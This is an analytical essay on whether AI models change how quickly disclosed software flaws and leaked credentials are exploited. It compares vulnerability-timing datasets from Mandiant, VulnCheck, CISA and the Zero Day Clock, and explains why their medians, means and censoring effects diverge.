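# Will AI widen or shrink the window between exposure and exploitation?

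## What the window is and how it is measured

The window between exposure and exploitation is the time from when a weakness becomes available to people who might misuse it to when one of them first does. The weakness is usually either a software flaw or a leaked credential, such as a password or the secret key a program uses to log in to another company's service. AI models that read and write code can help both attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes attackers using them to turn the published description of a flaw into a working attack, and software makers using them to write the fix. Whether AI widens or shrinks the window is partly a factual question, but the answer also depends on which period "window" refers to.

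### The events in each case

A software flaw starts as a mistake that nobody has noticed. Usually a researcher finds it and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that makes the software. The vendor confirms the problem, then writes, tests and releases a patch. At about the same time it discloses the flaw in a public notice that lists the affected versions, and the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue with an identifier and a publication date. Later somebody may publish an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage, and somebody may attack real systems. If investigators notice the attacks, the flaw may go into a known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks, such as the one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Meanwhile every organisation that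 runs the software has to find its affected machines, test the patch and install it.

The order of events varies a good deal. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, works with six events. Its *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts 720 conceivable orders before ruling out those that break cause and effect. Publication of an exploit and the first observed attack are separate events, and either can come first. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when attackers use it before the product's maker has a fix, and an n-day when they use it after disclosure.

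A single event, such as the release of a fix, can have several dates. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) describes how one fix for Apache James, a free mail server, reached the public. The corrected component appeared in a public store of software packages on 19 October 2017. The project announced a security release at 23:14 that evening, and the code appeared on the hosting site GitHub at 05:57 the next morning. Anyone who watched the package store may have had most of a day's start on administrators who waited for the announcement. Early fixes were common in the paper's dataset, where 268 of 312 flaws had a fix before disclosure and only 19 had one after it.

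A leaked credential has a shorter history. There is no patch to write and usually no exploit to build, because whoever holds the password can log in. The history begins when the credential leaks, for example when a developer pastes an access key into public code or thieves post a company's customer passwords in bulk. Somebody then discovers it, perhaps a criminal or the company itself, and somebody uses it. The owner revokes it, so that it stops working, and warns the people whose accounts are at risk. The warning matters because people reuse passwords, as Murphy and Stone point out. A shop can cancel a stolen password on its own site, but not on the customer's email account, where the same password may still work.

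### Three intervals

These events define three lengths of time. The time to exploitation runs from exposure to the first known hostile use, and it is negative when the attack came first. The response time runs from exposure until the defender closes the weakness, by installing a patch, revoking a key or warning the people affected. The unprotected period is the time when attackers can use the weakness and the defender has not yet closed it. For a software flaw, the date of public disclosure has to be used as the date of exposure, because the day a hostile group privately found the flaw rarely becomes public.

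The three can be far apart. Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw and releases a patch on 1 May. Investigators later find that the first attack took place on 28 April. Exploit code appears on a public website on 3 May, a KEV catalogue lists the flaw on 10 May, and one company installs the patch on 13 June.

| Interval | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploitation, by first attack | 1 May | 28 April | −3 |
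| Time to exploitation, by catalogue listing | 1 May | 10 May | +9 |
| Response time | 1 May | 13 June | 43 |
| Unprotected period | 28 April | 13 June | 46 |

The same flaw counts as a zero-day by one date and as a flaw attacked after nine days by the other. A catalogue can list a flaw only after somebody has seen an attack, so listing dates make attackers look slower than they were. Recorded dates contain other errors too. To keep such figures comparable, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, give every interval one start and one end, and keep negative values. Among 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, they could date the disclosure for 98%, the first published exploit for 36%, a patch for 16% and a report to the vendor for none. Each organisation installs patches on its own dates, which are not public, so there is less public data on the unprotected period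 than on any other interval, although it matters most to the person at risk.

If the first attack marks the day on which attackers became able to use a flaw, the three quantities fit together simply:

unprotected period = response time − time to exploitation

In the example this is 43 − (−3) = 46. If the result is below zero, the defender finished first and there was no unprotected period. Attackers may have been able to use the flaw for some time before anyone caught them, so the true figure can be larger.

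The equation also shows why "shrinking the window" is ambiguous, since a shorter time to exploitation can come with either a longer or a shorter unprotected period. Suppose instead that attackers would first have used the invented flaw on 21 May without AI, but use it on 6 May with AI. If the patch still goes in on 13 June, the time to exploitation shrinks from 20 days to 5, while the unprotected period grows from 23 days to 38. If AI also helps the administrator, who installs the patch on 11 May, the time to exploitation is still 5 days, but the unprotected period is also 5 days, compared with 23 without AI.

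Leaked credentials are different because an attacker needs no preparation to use them. The unprotected period begins when a credential leaks and lasts until its owner revokes it. If a key leaks at nine o'clock and its owner revokes it at noon, it is open to misuse for three hours. Faster attackers make it more likely that someone gets in before noon, but they do not lengthen the period.

These periods are harder to measure in a real case. Murphy and Stone retell the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting company. The developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a flaw on 6 March. Equifax staff patched within days but missed one old application. Intruders began their attack through it on 13 May, and the company did not spot the unusual traffic and shut the application down until 30 July. By those dates, the time to exploitation was nearly ten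 weeks, the response time about 21 weeks and the unprotected period about eleven. But those dates come from one company, and time to exploitation is measured for a flaw worldwide, while the unprotected period is measured for a particular machine. If attackers elsewhere already had a working exploit in March, Equifax was unprotected for most of the 21 weeks and was lucky not to be attacked in the first ten. The intruders also took records on about 148 million Americans, which was a separate exposure with its own dates.

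The date of "first known hostile use" also depends on which uses count as hostile. WannaCry, a program that spread itself across hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and demanded ransom, began about two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. If WannaCry counts as the first hostile use, the time to exploitation was about +60 days. But the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for years, and Murphy and Stone say the agency may have used it. If that use counts as hostile, the figure is minus several years.

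### Where the measurements come from

Systematic dating of these events goes back at least to 2000, when *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh) proposed a life cycle for flaws with seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Computers, in this scheme, move between being hardened, vulnerable and compromised. Arbaugh and his colleagues applied it to the three flaws with the most incidents in CERT/CC's files for 1996 to 1999. One was in phf, a small web program for looking up names and telephone numbers. Its discoverer disclosed the flaw on 5 February 1996, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. The first known attack script appeared in June, but break-ins rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998. For all three flaws, patches were available at least a month before anyone reported intrusions.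 Arbaugh and his colleagues concluded that automating the attack, more than disclosing the flaw, set off the mass break-ins, and that administrators could have prevented almost all of them by installing the patches. The data came from sites that chose to report, so they do not give the true number of intrusions. The finding about automation bears directly on AI, since "scripting" in their scheme covers any simplification that lets less skilled people attack.

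In the same year, Bruce Schneier used similar language with a different meaning. His "window of exposure" (Schneier 2000, in *Crypto-Gram*) stays open until users have installed the vendor's patch. Its size is the area under a curve of risk over time, and the risk rises with the number of people able to exploit the flaw. This window is close to the unprotected period, and it grows when attackers move sooner. Later writers have not settled on one usage. A 2015 framework by Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapt, uses "time of exposure" for the time between a fix's release and its installation. Murphy and Stone use "window" both for the time users have to install a patch and for the time attackers have to use a zero-day.

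Large-scale measurement began in 2006, when Stefan Frei and colleagues published a study of discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch dates. *Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2009; published as a book chapter in 2010) extended that work, using some 27,000 flaws disclosed between 1996 and 2008. It subtracts the disclosure date from the date of every other event, so an exploit published two days before disclosure scores −2. Within 30 days of disclosure, exploits existed for 94% of the 9,243 flaws with a dated exploit, and patches existed for 72% of the 3,593 flaws with a dated patch from seven large vendors. Only 743 flaws were in both sets, so the two percentages describe mostly different flaws. The 94% is not a share of all flaws, because a flaw entered the exploit set only if somebody had published an exploit for it. The publication of an exploit also does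 not show that anyone used it in an attack.

Frei and colleagues also separated the delays that software users can control from those they cannot. Until a patch exists, users can at best work around the flaw. Once it exists, the delay is mostly up to them. Some install the patch within hours and others never do, so Frei and colleagues treated installation as a spread of dates across a population of users.

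### The argument about AI

The worry that AI will make all this worse can be set out in four steps.

1. The time to exploitation has fallen.
2. AI is a cause of the fall.
3. Defenders have not sped up by as much.
4. So the harm from exposures will rise.

The best-known evidence that the window has shrunk comes from Google's security researchers. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated −7 days, counted from the release of the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages don't show what caused the drop. Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner, of Google's Mandiant unit, had already reported an average of five days for flaws disclosed and exploited in 2023, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note. If these figures are comparable, about 58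 of the 70 days had gone by then, when AI models were much weaker at this kind of work than today's. AI could still explain the most recent part of the fall or a future one, but the long trend is poor evidence that AI is shrinking the window.

"Defenders" in the third step covers several groups, which may move at different speeds. Murphy and Stone are concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They argue that vendors' speed in writing fixes is not what holds most systems back, and cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. AI could help here too, and they grant that an automatic inventory of machines might have found the server Equifax forgot. But they doubt that the organisations most in need of such tools will pay for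 them and integrate them in time.

The step from timing to harm is the weakest of the four. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks more than a shortage of vulnerable targets has. If AI relieves that shortage, harm could rise even if the first attack on each flaw came no sooner. The first attack can also come much earlier or later with little change in the damage. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, whose 2012 study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

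## How soon disclosed flaws are attacked

The argument about AI starts from the claim that the time to exploitation has fallen. The best-known evidence for this is Mandiant's falling average, but other organisations' figures have moved far less. CISA's catalogue has shown no trend since 2022. VulnCheck, a security firm that keeps a much longer list of attacked flaws, has some figures that suggest faster attacks and others that suggest the opposite. These figures could all be right, because they cover different flaws and measure the time between different events.

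### Google's average

Mandiant began the series when it was still part of the security company FireEye. According to HSToday, the first study covered 60 flaws from the beginning of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. For each flaw, the analysts counted the days from the patch's release to the first observed attack. Attackers exploited most of the 60 before a patch existed and more than a quarter within a month after its release.

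The study, which Google Cloud now hosts, measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch and treats the time from disclosure to patch separately. That gap averaged about nine days, though in 59% of cases the vendor released the patch on the day of disclosure. A few slow cases raised the average, such as a Windows flaw that became public in December 2018 and had no patch until the following May.

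Later accounts have confused the starting point. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a digest for security researchers, describes the average as the time before or after public disclosure, but then counts attacks from the release of the patch. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which compares claims about AI with a decade of public vulnerability records, describes the interval as running from the patch to the first observed attack.

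Counting from the patch rather than from disclosure made little difference when the mean was 63 days, but it matters now. If vendors still took an average of nine days to patch a flaw after disclosure, the −7 days estimated for 2025 would be +2 days when counted from disclosure. That would still be alarmingly fast, but it would mean that attacks began on average two days after disclosure, not a week before it.

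The average must include zero-days, because the mean could not be below zero if every attack came after a patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* also gives the growing lead of zero-days over n-days as one reason the mean fell in 2023.

The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. These figures come from small sets of flaws, 246 for 2021–22 and 138 for 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's security forum, splits the 138 into 97 zero-days, which were attacked before a patch was available, and 41 n-days, which were attacked after. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that some of the 138 dates are estimates, because the date of a first attack often never becomes public, or only the month or quarter does.

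Despite the mean of 63 days, administrators in 2018 usually had no time to patch these flaws, because attackers exploited most of them before the patch was released. The median time was therefore zero or less. If the mean covers the whole set, a minority of flaws exploited much later raised it.

Mandiant's mean time to exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to 5 in 2023, and the growing share of zero-days probably explains only part of that drop. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, gives a split of 62% zero-days to 38% n-days for 2021–22. If every zero-day counted as zero days, the n-days must have averaged about 84 days to produce the overall mean of 32. If n-days had still averaged 84 in 2023, when zero-days made up 70% of the set, the mean would have been 25 days. The shift towards zero-days could explain the whole drop only if attackers in both periods were using them some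 three months before the patch on average. Otherwise, the rest of the drop came from n-days that attackers reached sooner, from fewer very late first attacks, or from investigators who traced zero-day attacks further back. Help Net Security notes that better detection could also account for some of the higher share of zero-days.

The mean time to exploit fell by another 12 days from 2023 to 2025, although the number of zero-days did not grow. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), analysts at Google, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Their annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for years.

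The figure also depends on what investigators happen to find. In September 2025 criminals sent extortion emails to companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for running a firm's finances and operations. Mandiant then found evidence that the break-ins had started by August, Help Net Security reports. Without that work, the average would have included a later date for the flaw. Each flaw also counts only once, however many groups use it. At least two groups attacked Microsoft SharePoint servers through a flaw before the patches of late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, but the average includes only the earliest attack.

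### Two catalogues

VulnCheck's list is the larger of the two catalogues. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined the 495 flaws that the firm added in the first half of 2026, measuring the time from publication of the CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation. It counts flaws by when they joined the list, whatever their age, so the 495 can include a flaw that became public in 2019 and was first exploited in 2026.

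Attackers had used 116 of the 495 flaws (23.4%) on or before the day the record came out, down slightly from 28.9% in 2025. But the median time from record to listing fell from 120 days to 80, which Garrity takes as a sign that attackers are moving faster.

That reading is doubtful, because Garrity also grouped the flaws by the half-year in which their records appeared. Roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 reached the list within 31 days, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Since the first-month count held steady, the drop in the median has to come from flaws that attackers reached in the second month or later. That drop could have happened without any attacker working faster. New CVE records rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, so the stock of known flaws is younger than it was, and an attacker who picked targets from it at random would hit younger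 flaws on average. Garrity's figures don't show whether this or faster attackers explain the drop.

The list also depends on who writes the records. A third of the new entries are flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those are in WordPress plugins. Garrity links the jump in attacked flaws since 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning CVE records to plugin flaws in bulk. An attack on a plugin flaw with no CVE record could not have entered the list. The mix of products also affects the measured speed. In the first half of 2026, attackers seemed to move faster than usual on security tools, developer tools, device management software and desktop applications, so a list with more of those would have a shorter median even if attackers treated each kind of product as before.

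CISA's catalogue is much smaller. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA was the first to report exploitation of 19 of the 495 flaws, while Patchstack was the first for 70.

Lbath and colleagues measured the time from each flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's catalogue. They included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days and whose records were at least 104 days old. Without these limits, recent flaws would look as if they were attacked sooner, because the later attacks on them have not happened yet. The median time was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24% and 30% of the flaws were listed on or before the day of their CVE record. Neither figure shows a trend.

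Lbath and colleagues also dated the first public exploit code for each flaw. It appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. One would expect the opposite change if AI were already producing many quick public exploits.

The 90-day limit makes the years comparable, but it also excludes every flaw that attackers took three months or more to exploit. Those late cases kept Mandiant's mean high in 2018, and some of them account for VulnCheck's median of 80 days. A median of 2 to 5 days reflects the flaws that were exploited quickly and would not show a change among the slower ones.

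### The 2026 count

Google's most recent figures give the number of attacked flaws but not the average delay between disclosure and attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports the main results. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Because CVE records multiplied over the same period, the 141 were still only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed.

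Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the count includes only flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period. It leaves out flaws disclosed earlier but first exploited in 2026, which VulnCheck includes. If anything, the 2026 figure is low, because some flaws disclosed in July and August will first be exploited later.

Most of the growth came from n-days. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, so n-days must have risen from about three to between six and seven. The share of zero-days among attacked flaws fell from roughly three quarters to a little over 60%, close to the figure for 2021–22. The negative numbers in Google's other series, the mean time to exploit, come from zero-days, so their smaller share may well push the 2026 mean above −7 days even though attackers are using more flaws each month.

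The flaws that Google rates as high-risk increased fastest, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months, which is four times the monthly rate. Google's analysts attributed the growth to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit dangerous flaws, and suggested that AI tools may be helping them. The totals are not enough to test either idea, because a flaw disclosed in January and first attacked in August counts the same as one attacked the day after disclosure. The evidence for speed comes from individual cases. After BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access software, disclosed a serious flaw in February 2026, Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within seven.

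### Why one series plunges and another stays flat

The four series differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Series | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's mean (Google Cloud) | Flaws it tracked as exploited, by period of disclosure | Patch | First observed attack | 63 days (2018–19) to −7 (2025, estimated) |
| VulnCheck's list (Garrity) | Flaws newly listed in the period, of any age | CVE record | Earliest evidence of attack | Median 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |
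| CISA's catalogue (Lbath and colleagues) | Flaws listed within 90 days of the record | CVE record | Listing | Median 2 to 5 days, every year from 2022 |
| Google's count (Markovic) | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period | No clock | No clock | 127 (2025) to 141 (January–August 2026) |

An invented example shows how the choice of statistic alone can make two series diverge. Ten flaws are each patched on the day of disclosure, and attackers first use them on days −20, −5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 30, 70, 200 and 343, counted from that day. In a later year, ten similar flaws are first attacked on days −297, −5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 30, 40, 70 and 80. Only three figures differ, because investigators have traced one zero-day back 297 days where they would once have found 20, and attackers have reached the two slowest flaws after 40 and 80 days instead of 200 and 343. The mean falls from 63 days to −7,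 while the median stays at 5.

| Measure | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63 days | −7 days |
| Median | 5 days | 5 days |
| Median of flaws attacked within 90 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| Attacked on or before day 0 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Attacked within 31 days | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The mean falls from 63 days to −7, while the other measures barely move, and the median with a 90-day limit even rises. The 297 days are plausible, since the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitraş studied had been in use for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Real attacks may not have followed this pattern, but anybody who sees only the mean cannot tell it from one in which attackers reached all ten flaws 70 days sooner. The two are very different for administrators, because in the invented case the people who had to patch seven of the ten flaws would have noticed no change.

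Whether a flaw counts as a zero-day depends on which event starts the clock. Suppose a vendor releases a patch ten days after disclosure, and attacks begin on the fourth day. Mandiant counts from the patch, so it records −6 days and classes the flaw as a zero-day. Counting from the CVE record, if it was published on the day of disclosure, gives +4 days. This probably helps explain why zero-days made up 70% of Mandiant's set in 2023, while only about a quarter of the flaws in the two catalogues show attacks by the day the record was published. The other likely reason is that the sources cover different kinds of flaws. Mandiant learns of many flaws by investigating break-ins, often at large organisations, and the three flaws it saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days in business servers. VulnCheck's list includes every WordPress plugin for which somebody has evidence of an attack.

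The choice of end event, first attack or catalogue listing, matters most for zero-days. If an investigator dates the first attack to a year before disclosure, it counts as −365 days in a mean. A catalogue organised by CVE record can hardly list a flaw long before the record exists, so an attack that began a year before disclosure and one that began the day before can both produce a listing on day 0. If attackers shifted heavily towards long-running zero-day campaigns, Mandiant's mean would drop steeply, but the median time to listing by CISA might not change.

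### Where the series agree

Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google estimates 0.23%, while Garrity gets 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws by the number of CVE records published in the same half-year. Much of the gap comes from older flaws and flaws in website plugins on VulnCheck's list. Garrity's ratio has been falling, from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, because the number of CVE records has grown much faster than the number of known attacks.

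Attackers exploit a substantial share of the flaws they use before an ordinary administrator could have acted. In both VulnCheck's list and CISA's catalogue, between 23% and 30% of the flaws had been attacked or listed by the day of the CVE record, and in Google's data well over half were attacked before the patch. Installing patches faster would not prevent the first attacks on these flaws. The share is not currently growing. It fell in VulnCheck's list in 2026 and shows no trend in CISA's catalogue, and the monthly averages imply that zero-days have fallen relative to n-days in Google's count.

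Many attackers who wait for a flaw to be disclosed exploit it soon afterwards. Attackers were most likely to first exploit the n-days in Mandiant's 2023 set within a month of the patch, and they had exploited nearly all of them within six months. In each half-year that Garrity compared, about 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days. The quick cases in CISA's catalogue take a few days.

The time to exploitation has fallen by Mandiant's mean, and perhaps for the months after disclosure in VulnCheck's list. For the first days after disclosure, there has been no measurable change since 2022, and with a median of only 2 to 5 days, there was little room for one. If attackers are becoming faster or more numerous, the sign to expect is a rise in the number of exploited flaws. That number is rising in both sources that track it. VulnCheck added 10% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than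 in the previous six months, and Google's monthly count is about two thirds higher than in 2025.

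## Why measured attack times can mislead

Even when analysts agree on which events start and end the window, their figures can mislead because many recorded dates are wrong and many attacks are never recorded. Several of these errors make attackers look faster in recent years even if their behaviour has not changed. This makes it hard to isolate any effect of AI, which would also appear in recent years.

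### Dates that record something else

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, traced every date in their November 2026 study to the record that supplied it. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 were only the date on which a KEV catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from machines that had recorded an attack directly, nearly all of them decoys belonging to the monitoring group Shadowserver. Another 343 came from posts in Telegram channels, where a language model had separated reports of attacks from other messages.

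The date a catalogue lists a flaw can be years later than the first attack, because maintainers add old cases in bulk. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws, and any that attackers first used in 2019 carry a date about two years too late. In all, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when somebody loaded a backlog.

A worse error turned up in the study's first run, on 28 October. Of its 5,620 exploitation dates, 40% came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The program that collected the entries had recorded the code's publication date as the date of an attack. Once Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected this, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. They also found a catalogue that had used the CVE record's publication time, to the second, for 11% of its listing dates. Accepting those dates would have raised the number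 of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second.

The study's main question was how long attackers can use a flaw before a fix exists. In the cleaned data, only 590 flaws, or 15.7%, had a dated patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 of these because their exploitation date fell on a bulk-loading day. They set aside another 89 because the patch and exploitation dates were the same, which left the order unknown. The patch came first in 307 of the remaining 366 cases. Exploitation came first in the other 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

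The 7.6-day figure is not a reliable measure of the attackers' usual head start. It comes from 59 flaws, fewer than 2% of the total. For 50 of them, the interval starts with a catalogue listing, and this late start makes it too short. For 42, the interval ends with a fix from Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux and often packages a fix some time after the original project has released it. That delay makes the interval too long, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 7.6 days.

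The date of disclosure can be wrong too. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects to the common practice of using the CVE record's publication date, which can come long after a flaw became public. (Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the free sources Jericho criticizes.) Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the CVE record appears on 10 March. The attack came four days after disclosure, but measured from the CVE record it came five days before, so the flaw is counted as a zero-day.

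### Averages

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164. The median time to publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. If the quicker half averaged about zero, the slower half must have averaged about 180 days. As in the invented example of ten flaws, a few very late cases can move the mean by weeks while barely changing the median.

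Even the median depends on which archives the analyst searches. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the first public exploit code appeared a median of 610 days after disclosure. That figure covers only flaws with evidence of attacks and only code published after disclosure. It does not reflect code published earlier on sites outside their sources.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

If a flaw became public last month and has already been attacked, the delay cannot have been longer than a month. Statisticians call this right-censoring: the observation ends before some of the events have happened. An analyst who counts only the attacks seen so far will find short delays for recent flaws, because attacks with longer delays have not happened yet.

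Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 100 flaws from each year. They exploit 25 by the day of disclosure, 15 in days 1 to 30, 20 in days 31 to 180 and 40 after that. This timetable is the same for every year, and only the length of observation differs.

| Time watched | Attacks seen | Median delay | Share hit by day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 100 | Between days 31 and 180 | 25% |
| 180 days | 60 | Between days 1 and 30 | 42% |
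| 30 days | 40 | Day 0 | 63% |

A chart of the three rows as successive years would wrongly show attacks moving closer to disclosure and the share of zero-days more than doubling.

Censoring can make the mean time to attack negative. Suppose the 25 early attacks come 20 days before disclosure on average, and the other three groups come 10, 100 and 600 days after it. The mean over the full period is about +257 days. If observation stops after 30 days, the mean is about −9 days, because the sample includes all the zero-days but misses most of the later attacks.

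### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock is a website that charts the time to exploitation by year, endorsed by many well-known people in the security industry. The median falls from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025 and 2026. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the yearly figures as of 11 May 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from the guide's percentages.

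| Year of the flaw | Exploited flaws | Median delay | Attacked by day 0 | Attacked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19%, about 52 | about 221 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31%, about 151 | about 335 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42%, about 212 | about 293 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48%, about 298 | about 322 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54%, about 261 | about 222 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 days | 68%, about 30 | about 14 |

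Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the page that sets out the method, acknowledges that censoring biases the latest years downward. It does not give the size of the bias, but the table allows a rough estimate. Suppose attackers had kept their 2018 pace, hitting 19 of every 100 flaws by day 0 and 50 by day 771. By May 2026 the 2025 flaws had been public for about four to sixteen months. If the 31 attacks between day 0 and day 771 came at an even rate, attacks on about 32 of the 100 flaws would have been recorded by then, including the 19 hit by day 0. Among those 32, the median would be 0 and the share hit by day 0 would be about 59%, a little more than the 54% in the table.

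So the zero for 2025 could appear even if attackers were as slow as in 2018. In reality, attacks probably cluster in the weeks after disclosure, so more than 32 would be observed and the bias would be weaker. The bias is even stronger for 2026, because the oldest flaws had been public for only about four months.

Censoring does not explain the earlier part of the fall. The flaws of 2023 had been public for at least 28 months, which is longer than 771 days, so at least half should have shown up. On the same assumptions, their median would be about 150 days or more, but the table gives 5.3. The counts support the same conclusion without any assumption about pace. About 250 of the 505 flaws from 2023 had been attacked within roughly five days, while the whole list for 2018 has only 273 after more than seven years. Censoring cannot account for so many early attacks, because it only removes late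 ones from a list.

Record-keeping probably explains much of the rest. Jericho points out that almost nobody kept a catalogue of exploited flaws in 2018. CISA opened its catalogue in late 2021, the year VulnCheck was founded. A flaw disclosed in 2018 that CISA listed on the first day has a measured delay of between 1,038 and 1,402 days, while one disclosed in 2021 and listed that day has a delay of at most 306 days. The start of a catalogue therefore produces a steep fall in measured delays, even if attackers used every flaw on the day it was disclosed.

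To reduce this effect, the Clock's operators use the date of public exploit code for older flaws without a timely listing. These dates make up 19% of the total, while 74% come from VulnCheck's list and 7% from CISA's. The chart therefore shows the time to published exploit code in many of the early years and the time to a reported attack in the later ones. The method has also changed. In an earlier description of Zero Day Clock, demonstration code on GitHub counted as an exploit and negative delays were set to zero. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse*, a narrative page on the same site, gives the 2021 median as 84 days, but the audited table gives 68.

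Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, a paper on EU product security law, checked the Clock against the EU's catalogue of exploited flaws. The median attack time in that catalogue fell from 202 days for flaws of 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. This is weak support for the Clock because, as Mayoral-Vilches concedes, 1,628 of the 1,632 entries are also in CISA's catalogue, and the years before late 2021 contain the same backlog. Lbath and colleagues found no trend from 2022 among the flaws that CISA listed quickly, so much of the later fall depends on flaws that it listed late. Recent years have had the least time to collect such flaws.

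How an analyst groups flaws can matter as much as the dates. The Clock takes most of its dates from VulnCheck's list, yet its median for 2026 is 0 days, while VulnCheck reports 80 days for the first half of the year. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifier, while the code behind VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* groups them by the year they joined the list. Grouping by listing year avoids censoring, but an imported backlog can then inflate the delays.

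These details are often lost when others quote the chart. Tom's Hardware reported that no flaw from the current year went unexploited for more than six weeks, compared with about 24% of the previous year's flaws. But the curve covers only flaws that attackers have already used, so it must reach zero at the longest delay seen so far. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) reported that the mean for 2026 was −23 hours by August. As the invented example showed, a young group of flaws that includes some zero-days would be expected to have a negative mean.

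Some of the measured acceleration may still be real, including part of the rise in flaws that attackers had used by day 0, from about 52 to between 260 and 300 in the Clock's table. But it is poor evidence about AI, because the median attack time had already fallen from 771 days to 5 for flaws from 2023. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the fall is real but does not attribute it to AI agents, since most of it happened before they were in practical use.

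### Attacks that nobody recorded

Every figure so far describes attacks that somebody noticed, connected to a particular flaw and made public. Sources differ widely in how many they count. In March 2026 CISA's catalogue had 1,536 entries, VulnCheck's had 4,621 and VulnDB had 6,810, according to Jericho. More than 800 of VulnDB's entries had no CVE identifier, so they cannot appear in any series built on CVE records.

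The counts of zero-days are further apart, with 320 in the Clock and 89 in VulnDB for 2024. Part of the gap probably comes from the Clock's rule that a flaw attacked on the day of disclosure is a zero-day, and part from late CVE records. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* puts n-days at more than 80% of the exploited flaws of the past four years, but Flashpoint owns VulnDB, so this figure is not independent evidence. The Clock's operators also discard any attack dated more than 180 days before disclosure, because they think most such dates are errors caused by late CVE records. That rule would also remove a real zero-day campaign that lasted 312 days, the average length Bilge and Dumitraş found.

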